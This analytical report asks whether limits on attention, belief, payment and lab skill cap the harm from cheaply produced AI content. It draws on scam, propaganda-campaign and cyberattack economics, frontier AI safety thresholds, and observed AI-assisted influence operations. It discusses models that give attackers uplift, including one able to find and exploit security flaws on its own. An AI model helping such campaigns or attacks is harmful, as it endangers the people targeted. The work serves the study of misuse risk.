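# Do Limits on Demand Cap the Harm from Cheap AI-Generated Content?

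## From making harmful content to causing harm

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Most people use it for ordinary work, such as drafting letters or fixing programs. Some use it to write false news articles, scam messages and code for breaking into computers, and governments and AI companies worry that others will use it for guidance on making biological weapons. All of these used to take more skilled labour. People who study the subject disagree about how much extra harm results from this saving in labour.

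In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI. They define harm as any outcome that leaves people or their interests worse off, and they measure risk by a harm's likelihood and size. Malicious use was a common cause, and most incidents hurt people other than the user. Some harm clearly occurs, but these reports cannot show how much of it AI added. The databases include only what somebody reported, and they record single events, so they miss damage that builds up slowly. Where a report left it unclear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers coded the worst case.

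### Cost, capability and harm

Suppose a propaganda office employs twenty people to write articles in English. With a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write on demand, two of them can write the same number. The articles are now cheaper, but the office can't do anything it couldn't do before. Now suppose a man who speaks no English uses the same model to write a fluent message to a pensioner in Leeds, which he couldn't have done without it. We can't tell from the price or fluency of the message whether the pensioner will lose any money.

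The man's gain is an example of uplift, which is the improvement in what a person can do with AI over what the same person could do with other available tools. If a free translation website would have given him an equally good message, the model gives him no uplift, however well it writes.

AI developers measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding when a model needs special safeguards, compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For one of its thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to consider what other public models can do, on the reasoning that one more release adds little risk if equally capable models with few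 safeguards are already in circulation. A model can therefore give substantial uplift over the tools of 2021 but almost none over its competitors.

Pass-through is the extent to which a fall in production cost increases realized harm. The term comes from economics, where it describes how much of a change in costs a firm passes on to its customers. Pass-through is zero if articles get cheaper but harm does not rise as a result, and full if harm rises in proportion to the saving.

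### Five steps

Most of the harms at issue require five steps. Someone has to produce the material, reach people with it, get them to believe it or at least reply, persuade them to act, and collect the result.

An invented story that a candidate for mayor accepted bribes now takes a minute to write. Real people, not automated accounts, then have to see it among everything else on their screens that day, and some of them have to believe it. Their belief affects the election only if it leads them to stay home or switch sides, and the candidate loses no vote from a reader who already planned to vote against them. The author succeeds only if enough votes change to make the candidate lose.

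A scam message follows the same route but meets different obstacles. Suppose a fraudster sends a text in a bank's name. The text has to get past the phone company's spam filter. The recipient then has to notice it, answer it, and send money, perhaps after a warning from her real bank. The last step, which investigators call cash-out, is turning the payment into money the fraudster can spend before someone freezes the account.

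A bottleneck is the step in such a chain that sets how much gets through, so improving the other steps adds little. A fraudster who can cash out only ten payments a week gains little from an eleventh victim, let alone from a thousand extra messages.

### Where the limits lie

A demand-side limit is a bottleneck in the audience's or victim's attention, interest, belief or willingness to act. The definition deliberately excludes spam filters and frozen bank accounts, because neither depends on what the victim wants or thinks. When researchers argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does, they mean that people have limited appetite for it.

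A downstream limit is any bottleneck that comes after production. These include all the demand-side limits and others such as payment, materials and hands-on skill.

Influence operations, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons differ in how much they depend on people's responses and how much on practical steps. An influence operation is an organized and usually covert attempt to shape opinion or behaviour in a target population. Once its material has reached people, its success depends almost entirely on how they respond. A scam needs both a willing victim and a working route for the money. Some cyberattacks depend on an employee opening the wrong file, while others exploit a flaw in a server and don't require anyone's cooperation. Someone trying to make a pathogen needs materials and must make procedures work in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle biological materials, but doesn't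 need to persuade anyone. Part of the lab work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing.

This report uses both terms because the narrow one alone would wrongly suggest that nothing limits biological weapons once the instructions exist. If it used only the broad one, readers could easily miss that public indifference gives some protection against lies but does nothing to stop a virus.

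"Demand" can also mean the number of people who want to do the harm. This number affects harm before any content is produced, so it is neither a demand-side nor a downstream limit as defined above. It still matters, because a cheap tool does no damage if nobody wants to use it, and a low enough price may tempt people who would not have bothered before.

### The supply-side view

In a supply-side threat model, harm grows because harmful material or know-how becomes cheaper or easier to produce. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) is an early and careful example, written by researchers at OpenAI, Georgetown University and Stanford after a workshop with thirty specialists in October 2021. It focused on GPT-3 and its contemporaries, which are weak by 2026 standards.

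They expected cheaper text to make propaganda worth attempting for more governments, firms and individuals. They also expected campaigns to grow, because output would no longer depend on the number of hired writers. Propagandists who poorly understood their target's language or culture would write more convincingly, which is uplift in the strict sense. Investigators often catch fake accounts because the accounts post identical wording, and a model that words every post differently would remove that clue.

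A short calculation supports the claim about cost. Let a worker earn a wage *w* per hour, and either write *H* posts in that hour or review *R* posts that a model has written. A fraction *p* of the model's posts are good enough to use. If running the model costs next to nothing, a usable post costs *w*/*H* when the worker writes it and *w*/(*pR*) when the worker only picks it out. The model is the cheaper option whenever

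*R*/*H* > 1/*p*.

If one in five of the model's posts is usable, the model saves money as long as a worker can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. That condition was already easy to meet in 2023.

The calculation covers the production of a usable post but not its effect on readers. Goldstein and colleagues knew this, and their own chain has four stages: somebody builds a model, the propagandist gets access to it, the material spreads, and it affects the target. They called clicks and shares "inadequate proxy measures of social influence" and described their scenarios as possibilities, not inevitabilities. They concluded that measures against the supply of misleading material would be partial solutions as long as demand for it stayed the same. They also pointed out that some operations can work even if nobody believes the material. For example, a government can bury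 an embarrassing story by flooding the discussion with other material to draw people's attention away.

Their account is supply-side because the constraints they identified on existing campaigns were resources, the quality of the message, and how easily others detect the operation. They argued that language models could loosen all three. That may well be right for a campaign with too few writers and a poor command of the language, but it is less obvious for one that already had plenty of staff and skill. In one of their clearest cases of a traceable effect, from 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran covert social media accounts, used Facebook, but no language models, to bring out protesters and counter-protesters at an Islamic centre in Houston.

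Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that scammers used to choose between sending one generic message to many people and spending hours on a message for one person. Now that each extra message costs almost nothing, the same system can research many targets and write to each of them individually. The paper cites a price of $2.50 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. This argument is stronger than one based on volume alone, because if tailored messages draw more answers than generic ones, cheaper production also increases the share of targets who respond.

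The supply-side view has its greatest practical influence in AI developers' safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent AI evaluator METR, lists twelve companies with such policies and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. These are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and the company would need new safeguards.

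OpenAI describes its thresholds as things a system "might be able to help someone do" or might do on its own. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Anthropic has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers models that could substitute for the scarce expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel weapons of this kind. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets its critical levels at the minimum abilities a model would need to complete them.

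These policies make claims about bottlenecks, some of them explicit. Treating a novice's improved knowledge as dangerous means assuming that a lack of knowledge was a large part of what stopped the novice. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI lists the expected risk as a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of attacks by non-state groups. Inferring how often attacks will happen from what a novice could do requires a claim about pass-through, which evidence about the model alone cannot establish.

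Even so, there is good reason to set thresholds this way. OpenAI uses the term "severe harm" only for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A company can't collect statistics on such events until they happen, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may need safeguards against harms that have never occurred. It tracks a category most closely only if there is a plausible causal path to severe harm and the outcome is one that people could not already bring about with the tools of, for example, 2021. A developer can also test and restrict its own model, but it has little control over how many people want to misuse it or how well a city's hospitals would cope.

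OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. The finding is based on benchmarks and expert tests of the model's capabilities, and it would hold even if no criminal ever used the model. By then OpenAI had begun to rewrite the 2025 framework, as Constantin reported that August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

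Developers treat persuasion differently, and it is the risk for which the audience's response is hardest to leave out. Google's category for harmful manipulation covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A model qualifies only if people would change their minds, so the definition includes a demand-side limit. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reason "entirely unpersuasive".

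Critics of the supply-side view reply that a shortage of attention, belief, payment or laboratory skill usually limited harm before production did. Where that is true, making content easier to produce mostly leads to more unread articles, unanswered messages and failed attempts.

### Kinds of evidence

Randomized trials measure uplift most cleanly because they assign access to AI by chance, but they usually test tasks that can't hurt anyone. Observed campaigns show what real propagandists and criminals did with AI, but only in the cases that someone detected. Complaint statistics count only the losses that victims report to the authorities. Forecasts collect specialists' judgments about events too rare to count, such as a biological attack carried out with AI's help.

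## When a bottleneck caps harm and when it does not

Critics of the supply-side view need to show more than that a step after production is hard. A propaganda office may fail mainly because few people read its articles, and cheaper articles could still increase the damage it does. The claim that a bottleneck caps harm, however cheap content becomes, depends on four premises:

1. A later step limits harm now.
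2. Cheaper production does not loosen that step.
3. Attackers cannot go around it.
4. Harm is proportional to what passes through it.

### Where each premise can fail

Some operations are limited by production, such as a campaign with too few writers. In these cases, harm rises as content gets cheaper, until readers' attention or some other step becomes the limit. Harm still has a ceiling, but it may be far above the present level.

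Cheaper production can also ease the bottleneck at the later step, as when a tailored scam message overcomes a victim's reluctance to reply. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "throughput uplift", which means more and faster attacks, from "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated ones. A shortage of readers limits the effect of more articles much more than it limits the effect of better ones.

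Attackers can get around a bottleneck when they find a route that skips that step. *Flattening Supply Chains* (Ali, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) models a creator whose audience can use the same technology to make its own content. Once production is cheap enough, all the consumers in the model bypass the creator. The model was meant for art and entertainment, but someone who wants to read that an election was stolen can likewise ask a chatbot for the article, and then it no longer matters how hard it is for propagandists to reach that reader.

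*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a paper on defending mobile networks, gives a condition for when a new route is worth finding. In simplified notation, an attacker gains by paying a cost *K* to discover one if

*K* < *B*(*n*² − *d*²),

where *d* is the yield of the existing, defended routes and *n* is the yield of the new one. *B* is larger when success is worth more to the attacker and smaller when effort costs more. The yields are squared because an attacker also puts more effort into a route that pays better.

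If *B* is $100,000, *n* is 0.9 and the defended routes yield 0.5, the new route is worth an extra $56,000, so an attacker who would have to spend $60,000 to find it does not switch. If defenders push the old yield down to 0.2, the new route is worth an extra $77,000 and the attacker switches. Stronger defences therefore drive out ordinary attackers but give the most capable ones more reason to look for a new route. AI may also lower *K*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls attempts to stop the spread of AI brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint, and an argument that relies on a single bottleneck has the same weakness.

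Finally, the same number of successes can do very different amounts of harm. A criminal who can launder ten payments a week may launder ten of $100 or ten of $10,000. If cheap messages bring in more victims than he can handle, he can keep only the richest, so losses rise while the number of payments stays the same. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) similarly treats the number of people exposed to harmful content and the harm from each exposure as separate things to reduce.

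The economist Charles Jones raises a more serious version of this problem in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He argues that "weak links", economists' term for the steps that hold back a whole process, slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks". An attacker who breaks one link can stop a system that many people depend on, and Jones gives the hacking of the financial system as an example. Harms of this kind are rare and very large, so counting how many attempts get through is a poor way to measure them.

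### How far the saving stretches a budget

The size of the saving depends on how much of the attacker's money went on production in the first place. Call that share *s*. If production becomes free and nothing else changes, a fixed budget buys at most

1/(1 − *s*)

times as many attempts as before.

Suppose a group has $10,000 and each attempt costs $10, of which $1 pays for writing. It can afford 1,000 attempts. If writing becomes free, each attempt costs $9 and the group can afford 1,111, or 1.11 times as many. If writing had cost $8 of the $10, making it free would cut the cost of each attempt to $2, and the group could afford 5,000, five times as many. For scams, the size of the increase depends partly on what share of a scam compound's costs goes to the people who write to victims.

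This formula is the limiting case of Amdahl's law, under which the gain from speeding up one part of a system depends on the fraction of time the system uses that part (Wikipedia, *Amdahl's law*). The same reasoning applies to whole economies. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) puts software at about 2% of the US economy, so by this formula, making software free would make the economy only about 2% larger.

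The formula also implies that the early savings matter most. With *s* at 80%, a 90% fall in the price of writing means the same budget pays for 3.6 times as many attempts. Cutting the price from there to zero multiplies that number by only 1.4. A group that has already automated its writing would therefore save little from still cheaper models.

All of this assumes that the attacker keeps working in the same way. Lu (2026) makes a similar point about computers, where the classical law assumes a fixed division of work but modern systems can reallocate it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of automation at work, warns that the share of steps exposed to AI can mislead when the steps depend on one another. A fraud that once needed a team on the telephone might run entirely on text once text is free. The 10% that the group used to spend on writing would then badly understate how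 much it saves.

### Running out of people to reach

More attempts produce more victims only while there are people left to reach. Suppose a fixed number of people would fall for a certain scam the first time they saw it, and that messages land on them at random. Let *m* be the average number of messages per susceptible person. Some people get several and some get none. With a large pool, the share who get none is close to *e*^(−*m*), where *e* is about 2.718, so the share reached is

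1 − *e*^(−*m*).

In a pool of 1,000 susceptible people, a scam with an *m* of 0.1 reaches 95. Sending ten times as many messages reaches 632, which is 6.6 times as many victims. If *m* starts at 3, the scam already reaches 950 people, and sending ten times as many messages reaches practically all 1,000, only 1.05 times as many. The increase is small because the pool was already close to saturation, meaning that most reachable people had already been reached.

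A cap on total harm may not limit an individual fraudster. Suppose ten fraudsters send equal numbers of messages to the second pool, so that each gets about 95 victims. If one of them adopts AI and sends ten times as many, his victims rise to about 525, because his message is now usually the first to arrive. The total rises only from 950 to 997, so his rivals would otherwise have defrauded almost all of his additional victims. A criminal's success with AI, even if perfectly documented, is therefore weak evidence that total harm has risen.

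*Small World* argues that attackers looking for the most promising victims in a finite population go after the same ones, so together they extract less than a single attacker would alone. The loss from this overlap grows as victims become rarer.

A pool of potential victims can also refill or grow. People who were once too careful get old or lonely, and last year's victims may fall for a new story. Better messages also make more people susceptible, so a tenfold increase in messages can come with a larger pool. Whether saturation limits harm therefore depends on the current value of *m* and how fast the pool grows, and researchers have to measure both.

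### Hard steps and full steps

Suppose an attack has three steps that succeed 50%, 10% and 1% of the time. Out of 100,000 attempts, 50,000 get past the first step, 5,000 past the second and 50 past the third. If AI raises the success rate of the first step to 100%, those numbers become 100,000, 10,000 and 100. Harm doubles, even though AI did nothing to improve the third step, where 99% of the remaining attempts fail.

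So a step at which most attempts fail need not be a bottleneck. Doubling any of the three success rates doubles the result, and so does doubling the number of attempts. The hardest step differs only in having more room for improvement. AI could raise its success rate a hundredfold, but could at most double the success rate of the first step.

Writers on security often use "bottleneck" more loosely. Rodriguez and colleagues define it as a stage "presenting significant hurdles for the attacker". They look for such stages because improvements there could change an attack most and defenders have a good chance of disrupting it there. That makes sense for choosing what to test and defend, but it doesn't imply that AI help at the easier stages is harmless.

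A step caps harm in the strict sense when it has a fixed capacity. Suppose the third step in the example is a launderer who can process ten payments, whoever sends them. Ten of the 5,000 attempts that reach this step succeed, and ten would still succeed if 10,000 reached it.

These two kinds of step can produce the same success rate, so a glut of material in front of the step is a better way to tell them apart. According to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, thieves can steal bank passwords easily and in bulk, but they need "money mules", people who pass stolen money on through their own accounts, and each mule can make only one or two transfers before the bank starts to reverse them. That limit would explain reports that stolen passwords sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, since a thief has little reason to pay for a password he can't turn into money.

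Attempts against a single target behave differently from attempts spread over many. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers a target with *n* defences, each of which fails with probability *p*. If all the attempts and defences are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)^*N*.

The three-step attack above succeeds once in 2,000 attempts. With that figure in place of *pⁿ*, the chance of at least one success is 5% after 100 attempts, 39% after 1,000 and 99% after 10,000. Extra attempts raise this chance almost in proportion while success is rare, and very little once it is nearly certain.

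The effect of making more attempts depends largely on whether they are independent. Lohn notes that a target that withstands one copy of an attack will usually withstand a million copies, which is why large automated attacks on a given target tend to all fail or all succeed. AI could make each attempt different, but Lohn finds that defenders can still keep up at modest cost. If each defence fails 43% of the time, every additional one forces the attacker to make about 2.3 times as many attempts, so seventeen more would offset a millionfold increase in attempts.

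This reassurance no longer holds if attackers can keep their progress. Against ten such defences, an attacker who has to beat all of them in a single attempt needs about 4,600 attempts on average, while one who learns how to defeat each defence for good fails only about thirteen times. The target's protection then depends on catching the attacker during those failures. In Lohn's example, a target has fifteen defences, each taking about twenty attempts to break, and a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. The chance that any of 100,000 attackers breaches it is still less than 5%.

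### New attackers

The cost-share formula assumes a fixed budget, which may be reasonable for one group but not for everyone who might attack. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) gives an attacker's expected gain as *pV* − *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of the target and *C* the cost of the attack. If an attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing $2,000, its expected return is $2 before costs. An attacker who wants to make money won't try it if it costs $3, but if it costs $1, even someone half as likely to succeed would break even on average.

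Lower costs lead to entry by attackers who previously stayed out. A small saving can have a large effect if many people were close to breaking even. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that the pool of attackers will grow as attacks need less technical knowledge, and adds that AI may help attackers hide where an attack came from. That would reduce the expected cost of getting caught, which is another part of *C*. Some newcomers don't want money. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that many of the people who make sexual images of others without consent are minors with little technical skill.

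New entrants do not always increase total harm, however. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing, the theft of passwords and account details through fake messages, to fishing in open waters. No phisher can keep others away from the victims, so newcomers keep arriving until the average phisher earns no more than he could elsewhere. Meanwhile, the amount of money available to steal shrinks, partly because people who lose money become more careful with what they have left.

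An invented example shows how the total can rise or fall. Suppose phishers take $100 an hour when almost nobody is phishing, and the average take falls by $1 for every 1,000 hours a week they work in total. People join until the average hourly take equals what an hour of phishing costs them, which is mostly the wage they give up.

| Cost of an hour | Total hours a week | Total stolen a week |
|---|---|---|
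| $80 | 20,000 | $1.6 million |
| $60 | 40,000 | $2.4 million |
| $40 | 60,000 | $2.4 million |
| $20 | 80,000 | $1.6 million |

Thefts rise by half when the cost of an hour falls from $80 to $60, but when it falls from $40 to $20, phishers work more and steal a third less. Herley and Florêncio believed that phishing had already passed the peak, and concluded that losses were probably falling even as the volume of phishing email grew. Their model can't establish this, because they deliberately put no figure on the pool of money. As evidence, they cited a PayPal executive who said in 2007 that phishing was not among the company's five largest loss threats. Cheaper attacks may therefore reduce total losses, but someone would have to test this for each crime.

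### Money moved to reach

Attackers can also put the money they save on content into reaching more people. In the cost-share example, the group that had spent $8,000 of its $10,000 on writing got five times as many attempts only because it moved that money to distribution. If it had kept its distribution budget at $2,000, its articles would have reached no more people than before.

The economics of complementary inputs explains why moving the money makes sense. Inputs are complements when neither can easily replace the other, as with articles and ways to distribute them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a production function in which unlimited amounts of every input but one leave total output equal to the amount of the one that is still scarce. A simple version for two inputs, content *C* and reach *R*, is

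output = 1/(1/*C* + 1/*R*).

If content and reach both equal 1, output is 0.5. Unlimited content raises it to 1 and no further. This cap is the bottleneck argument in its simplest form. But unlimited content also makes additional reach more valuable. Doubling reach would have raised output by a third before, but now it doubles output. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist Autor on the general point that when automation makes some steps cheaper, "this increases the value of the remaining human links".

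The gains from moving resources can be large. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) models a simple economy in which all tasks are complements. If nine-tenths of the tasks become almost free, output rises at least tenfold once the economy moves its resources to the remaining tenth. The same would hold for an influence operation that could buy unlimited reach at a constant price.

In practice, the price of reaching readers may rise if many propagandists spend their savings in the same advertising market, because they bid against one another for the same readers. Jones notes in lecture slides that bottlenecks "are the source of scarcity and hence earn high returns", so part of what propagandists save on content may go to whoever sells access to readers. A bottleneck therefore caps harm most firmly when money cannot widen it.

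### What each model predicts

Researchers can compare the supply-side and bottleneck models by looking at the same four things before and after content becomes cheaper.

| What to measure | Supply-side model | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Rise | May also rise, unless production was a small part of the cost |
| Success per attempt | Holds steady, or rises if AI improves quality | Falls about as fast as attempts rise |
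| Total harm | Rises at least in step with attempts | Stays roughly level |
| Who attacks | Newcomers without skill or staff, who succeed | Mostly groups that control the scarce step; newcomers try and gain little |

A rise in attempts fits both models, although it is the easiest of the four to count and the most common in news reports. Herley and Florêncio read rising activity as a sign of failure, just as fishing boats stay out longer when there are fewer fish. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) starts from a similar gap between the many possible attacks on internet users and the actual harm, since most users seem to get through each year unharmed. It explains that an attack on a mass of people has to pay on average. Knowing a dog's name might open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

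Total harm depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If attempts rise tenfold, harm is unchanged when the success rate falls to a tenth of its earlier level, but doubles when the rate falls only to a fifth. The second case is partial pass-through, in which harm rises by less than attempts do. Neither model in its pure form predicts this, yet it may well be the most common result.

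Unskilled newcomers fail more often than experienced criminals, so they lower the average success rate even if criminals have not run out of victims and every experienced group does as well as before. Researchers can account for this by following the same groups over time and counting newcomers separately. If banks improve their fraud checks in the same year that scammers adopt AI, losses may also stay level even though AI made the scams more effective. Researchers could detect this only by comparing those banks with similar ones that did not improve their checks.

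## Limited attention: does more content reach more people?

An influence operation can publish any number of articles, but people have limited time to read them. Suppose a million users of a social network each look at 200 posts a day, for a total of 200 million views. The average post gets 200 views if the network carries one million new posts that day, but only 20 if it carries ten million. Extra posts barely raise the total number of views, because people can spend a little more time on their phones, but not ten times more.

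A small number of posts on social networks get most of the views. Hardly anybody sees the rest, so few posts get close to the average number. The networks rank posts for each user, largely by how likely that user is to watch, like or reply to them.

One propagandist may still gain by writing more, as one fraudster could when many target the same victims. Suppose he writes 1,000 of the 100,000 posts on a subject, and each post is equally likely to appear in a feed. He gets 1% of the views. If he writes 10,000 and nobody else writes more, he gets about 9%. If everyone else also writes ten times as much, he is back to 1%. In practice he would probably get a smaller share, because ranking software pushes down posts that people scroll past.

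### The distribution argument

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have made the best-known case that limited attention protects the public from cheap disinformation. In *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* they wrote that the bottleneck "has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it", and that AI had not changed this. They concluded that watermarks and detectors for AI-generated content address the wrong step.

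Kapoor and Narayanan checked their view against the 2024 elections in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. WIRED had collected 78 cases from around the world of people using AI to make political content. Kapoor and Narayanan judged whether each case was meant to deceive. For those that were, they estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

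Half of the cases, 39, involved no intent to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists had AI avatars read the news so that the government could not punish the presenters. For the other 39, a video editor, Photoshop expert or voice actor could have made similar content for a few hundred dollars at most. In New Hampshire, for example, voters got a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. It was a single fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily.

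Their third conclusion was that demand explains more than supply. People look for information that fits what they already think, so extra false content competes for the same readers and mostly reaches partisans who agree with it. If poor fakes work on these readers, better fakes add little. This is more an argument about audiences than a count from the database, but it fits another figure they cite. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the 2024 US election, found crude edits and mislabelled footage seven times as often as AI-generated content.

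The cost estimate is convincing for single items. At $200 each, 39 fakes cost $7,800, which a political party can easily afford. A thousand would cost $200,000, so AI matters much more to someone who wants to publish in bulk, but limited attention should also reduce the effect of bulk publishing the most. Kapoor and Narayanan caution that their analysis may apply best to close, polarized races in which the main parties are equally able to reach voters, because those voters already have all the partisan material they want. In a local election that nobody covers, a propagandist might face much less competition.

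### Campaigns that adopted AI

The closest thing to a natural experiment comes from DCWeekly.org, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites, mainly the Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the source. On 20 September they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles instead. The date is clear because parts of their prompts began to appear in the published text.

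*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site before and after the switch, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The baseline was the busier part of the earlier period, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the increase. The range of subjects also widened, because the operators could now translate Russian state media and give mainstream reports the slant they wanted. In a survey of 880 Americans, articles from the two periods were about equally persuasive, and readers found the site equally credible.

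So AI let the operators publish more without any visible loss of quality. The comparison covers output and quality but not readership, which is what limited attention would hold down. It also covers only one site, with no control group, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things in the operation may have changed at the same time.

The details of the case favour the distribution argument. Copying articles had already taken the operators almost no effort, so AI helped them more by widening their choice of usable material than by saving labour. The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make DCWeekly look like a working newspaper, in which the operators could place just over a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one of these stories, which claimed that Ukraine's president,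 Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts.

Earlier Russian efforts reached large audiences without language models. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency employed 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its height, around the 2016 US election. It spread them across 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. DCWeekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the months that Wack and colleagues studied. This single website produced about two-thirds as much as the agency, but that doesn't mean its audience was two-thirds as large.

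Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, found a similar pattern in nine other campaigns that used AI, most of them aligned with Russia or China. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) report in *Cheap Tricks* that the operators produced more content, and faster, but the quality stayed low and few genuine users responded. A Russian campaign known as CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025, but its posts drew very few likes, comments or shares. Another, Doppelgänger, imitated the *Washington Post* and Fox News but often failed to interest anyone outside existing pro-Kremlin communities.

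One of the nine is hard to explain as an attempt to influence people. Accounts using the methods of a campaign called Sneer Review posted both for and against China, and repeated the same comments week after week. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy think a commercial firm was probably working for several clients at once. Such a firm can show its clients a growing number of posts whether or not people read them, which may be one reason output keeps rising when reach does not.

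OpenAI sees such campaigns through the accounts that operators use to write their material. It rates their impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for activity that stays on one platform and in one community, to Category Six, for operations that prompt a policy response or a call to violence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two campaigns from China. One blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Neither gained much authentic engagement, and OpenAI put the second in Category One.

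A Russian campaign did somewhat better. Its operators ran the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank with an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) places the campaign at the lower end of Category Three, meaning it was active on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching a real audience. Typical posts got few views, but the Telegram channels linked to the campaign generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising the institute's website. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the site, 34 were copies of other people's work, so operators could still fill a website largely by copying three years after DCWeekly switched to AI.

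### What the counts miss

These campaigns were all detected, and crude ones are easier to detect. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy note that the networks they describe were easy to recognize as inauthentic. OpenAI can observe only its own users, and it reports that China's strategy for covert online operations favours Chinese models run on operators' own machines. The published record therefore shows that many AI-assisted campaigns reached almost nobody. It is much weaker evidence that none reached a large audience unnoticed, particularly in private messaging groups, where outsiders can't measure reach.

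Engagement is also a poor measure of reach, the number of real people who see a piece of content. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence buys fake engagement every year or so to test social networks' defences. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts 2026) reports on the latest round, in late 2025, which also included adverts run from fake accounts on five platforms. For €130, the adverts got 206,234 views and 200 likes, or about one like per thousand views. At that rate, a propaganda post with no likes could easily have had several hundred viewers.

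View counts can also overstate an audience. The same researchers found that €10 would buy 156,000 fake views on X. Shadow Play, one of the nine campaigns Graphika studied, ran at least 30 YouTube channels that praised China and collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Some of its videos had no comments, and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. It is hard to tell from outside whether Shadow Play had a very large, silent audience or inflated numbers.

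### More posts and the best post

The reach of a typical post may be the wrong thing to measure, because a propagandist who publishes a thousand posts may not mind if 999 fail, as long as one spreads widely.

Views are often said to be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large successes are rare but much less rare than they would be for something like human height. A simple form of this is

share of posts with more than *x* views = (*x*₀/*x*)^*a*,

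where *x*₀ is the smallest number of views a post gets and *a* is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means more frequent large successes. Among *n* independent posts, the views of the most successful one grow in proportion to *n*^(1/*a*). With an exponent of 1.5, ten times as many posts give a top post about 4.6 times as large, because 10^(1/1.5) is about 4.6.

Suppose every post gets at least 10 views. With the same exponent, half of all posts get fewer than 16. The best of 100 posts typically gets about 275, and the best of 1,000 about 1,280. Going from 100 posts to 1,000 also raises total views roughly tenfold, because each new post adds its own. If attention works like this, more content reaches more people, even though nearly every post gets few views.

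But posting more is a slow way to get a hugely popular post. Under these assumptions, a propagandist would need about 22 million posts for an even chance that one passes a million views. A larger starting audience helps far more. If an account has enough followers to get a hundred times as many views on every post, its best post also gets a hundred times as many. To achieve the same increase through volume alone, the propagandist would have to write a thousand times as many posts.

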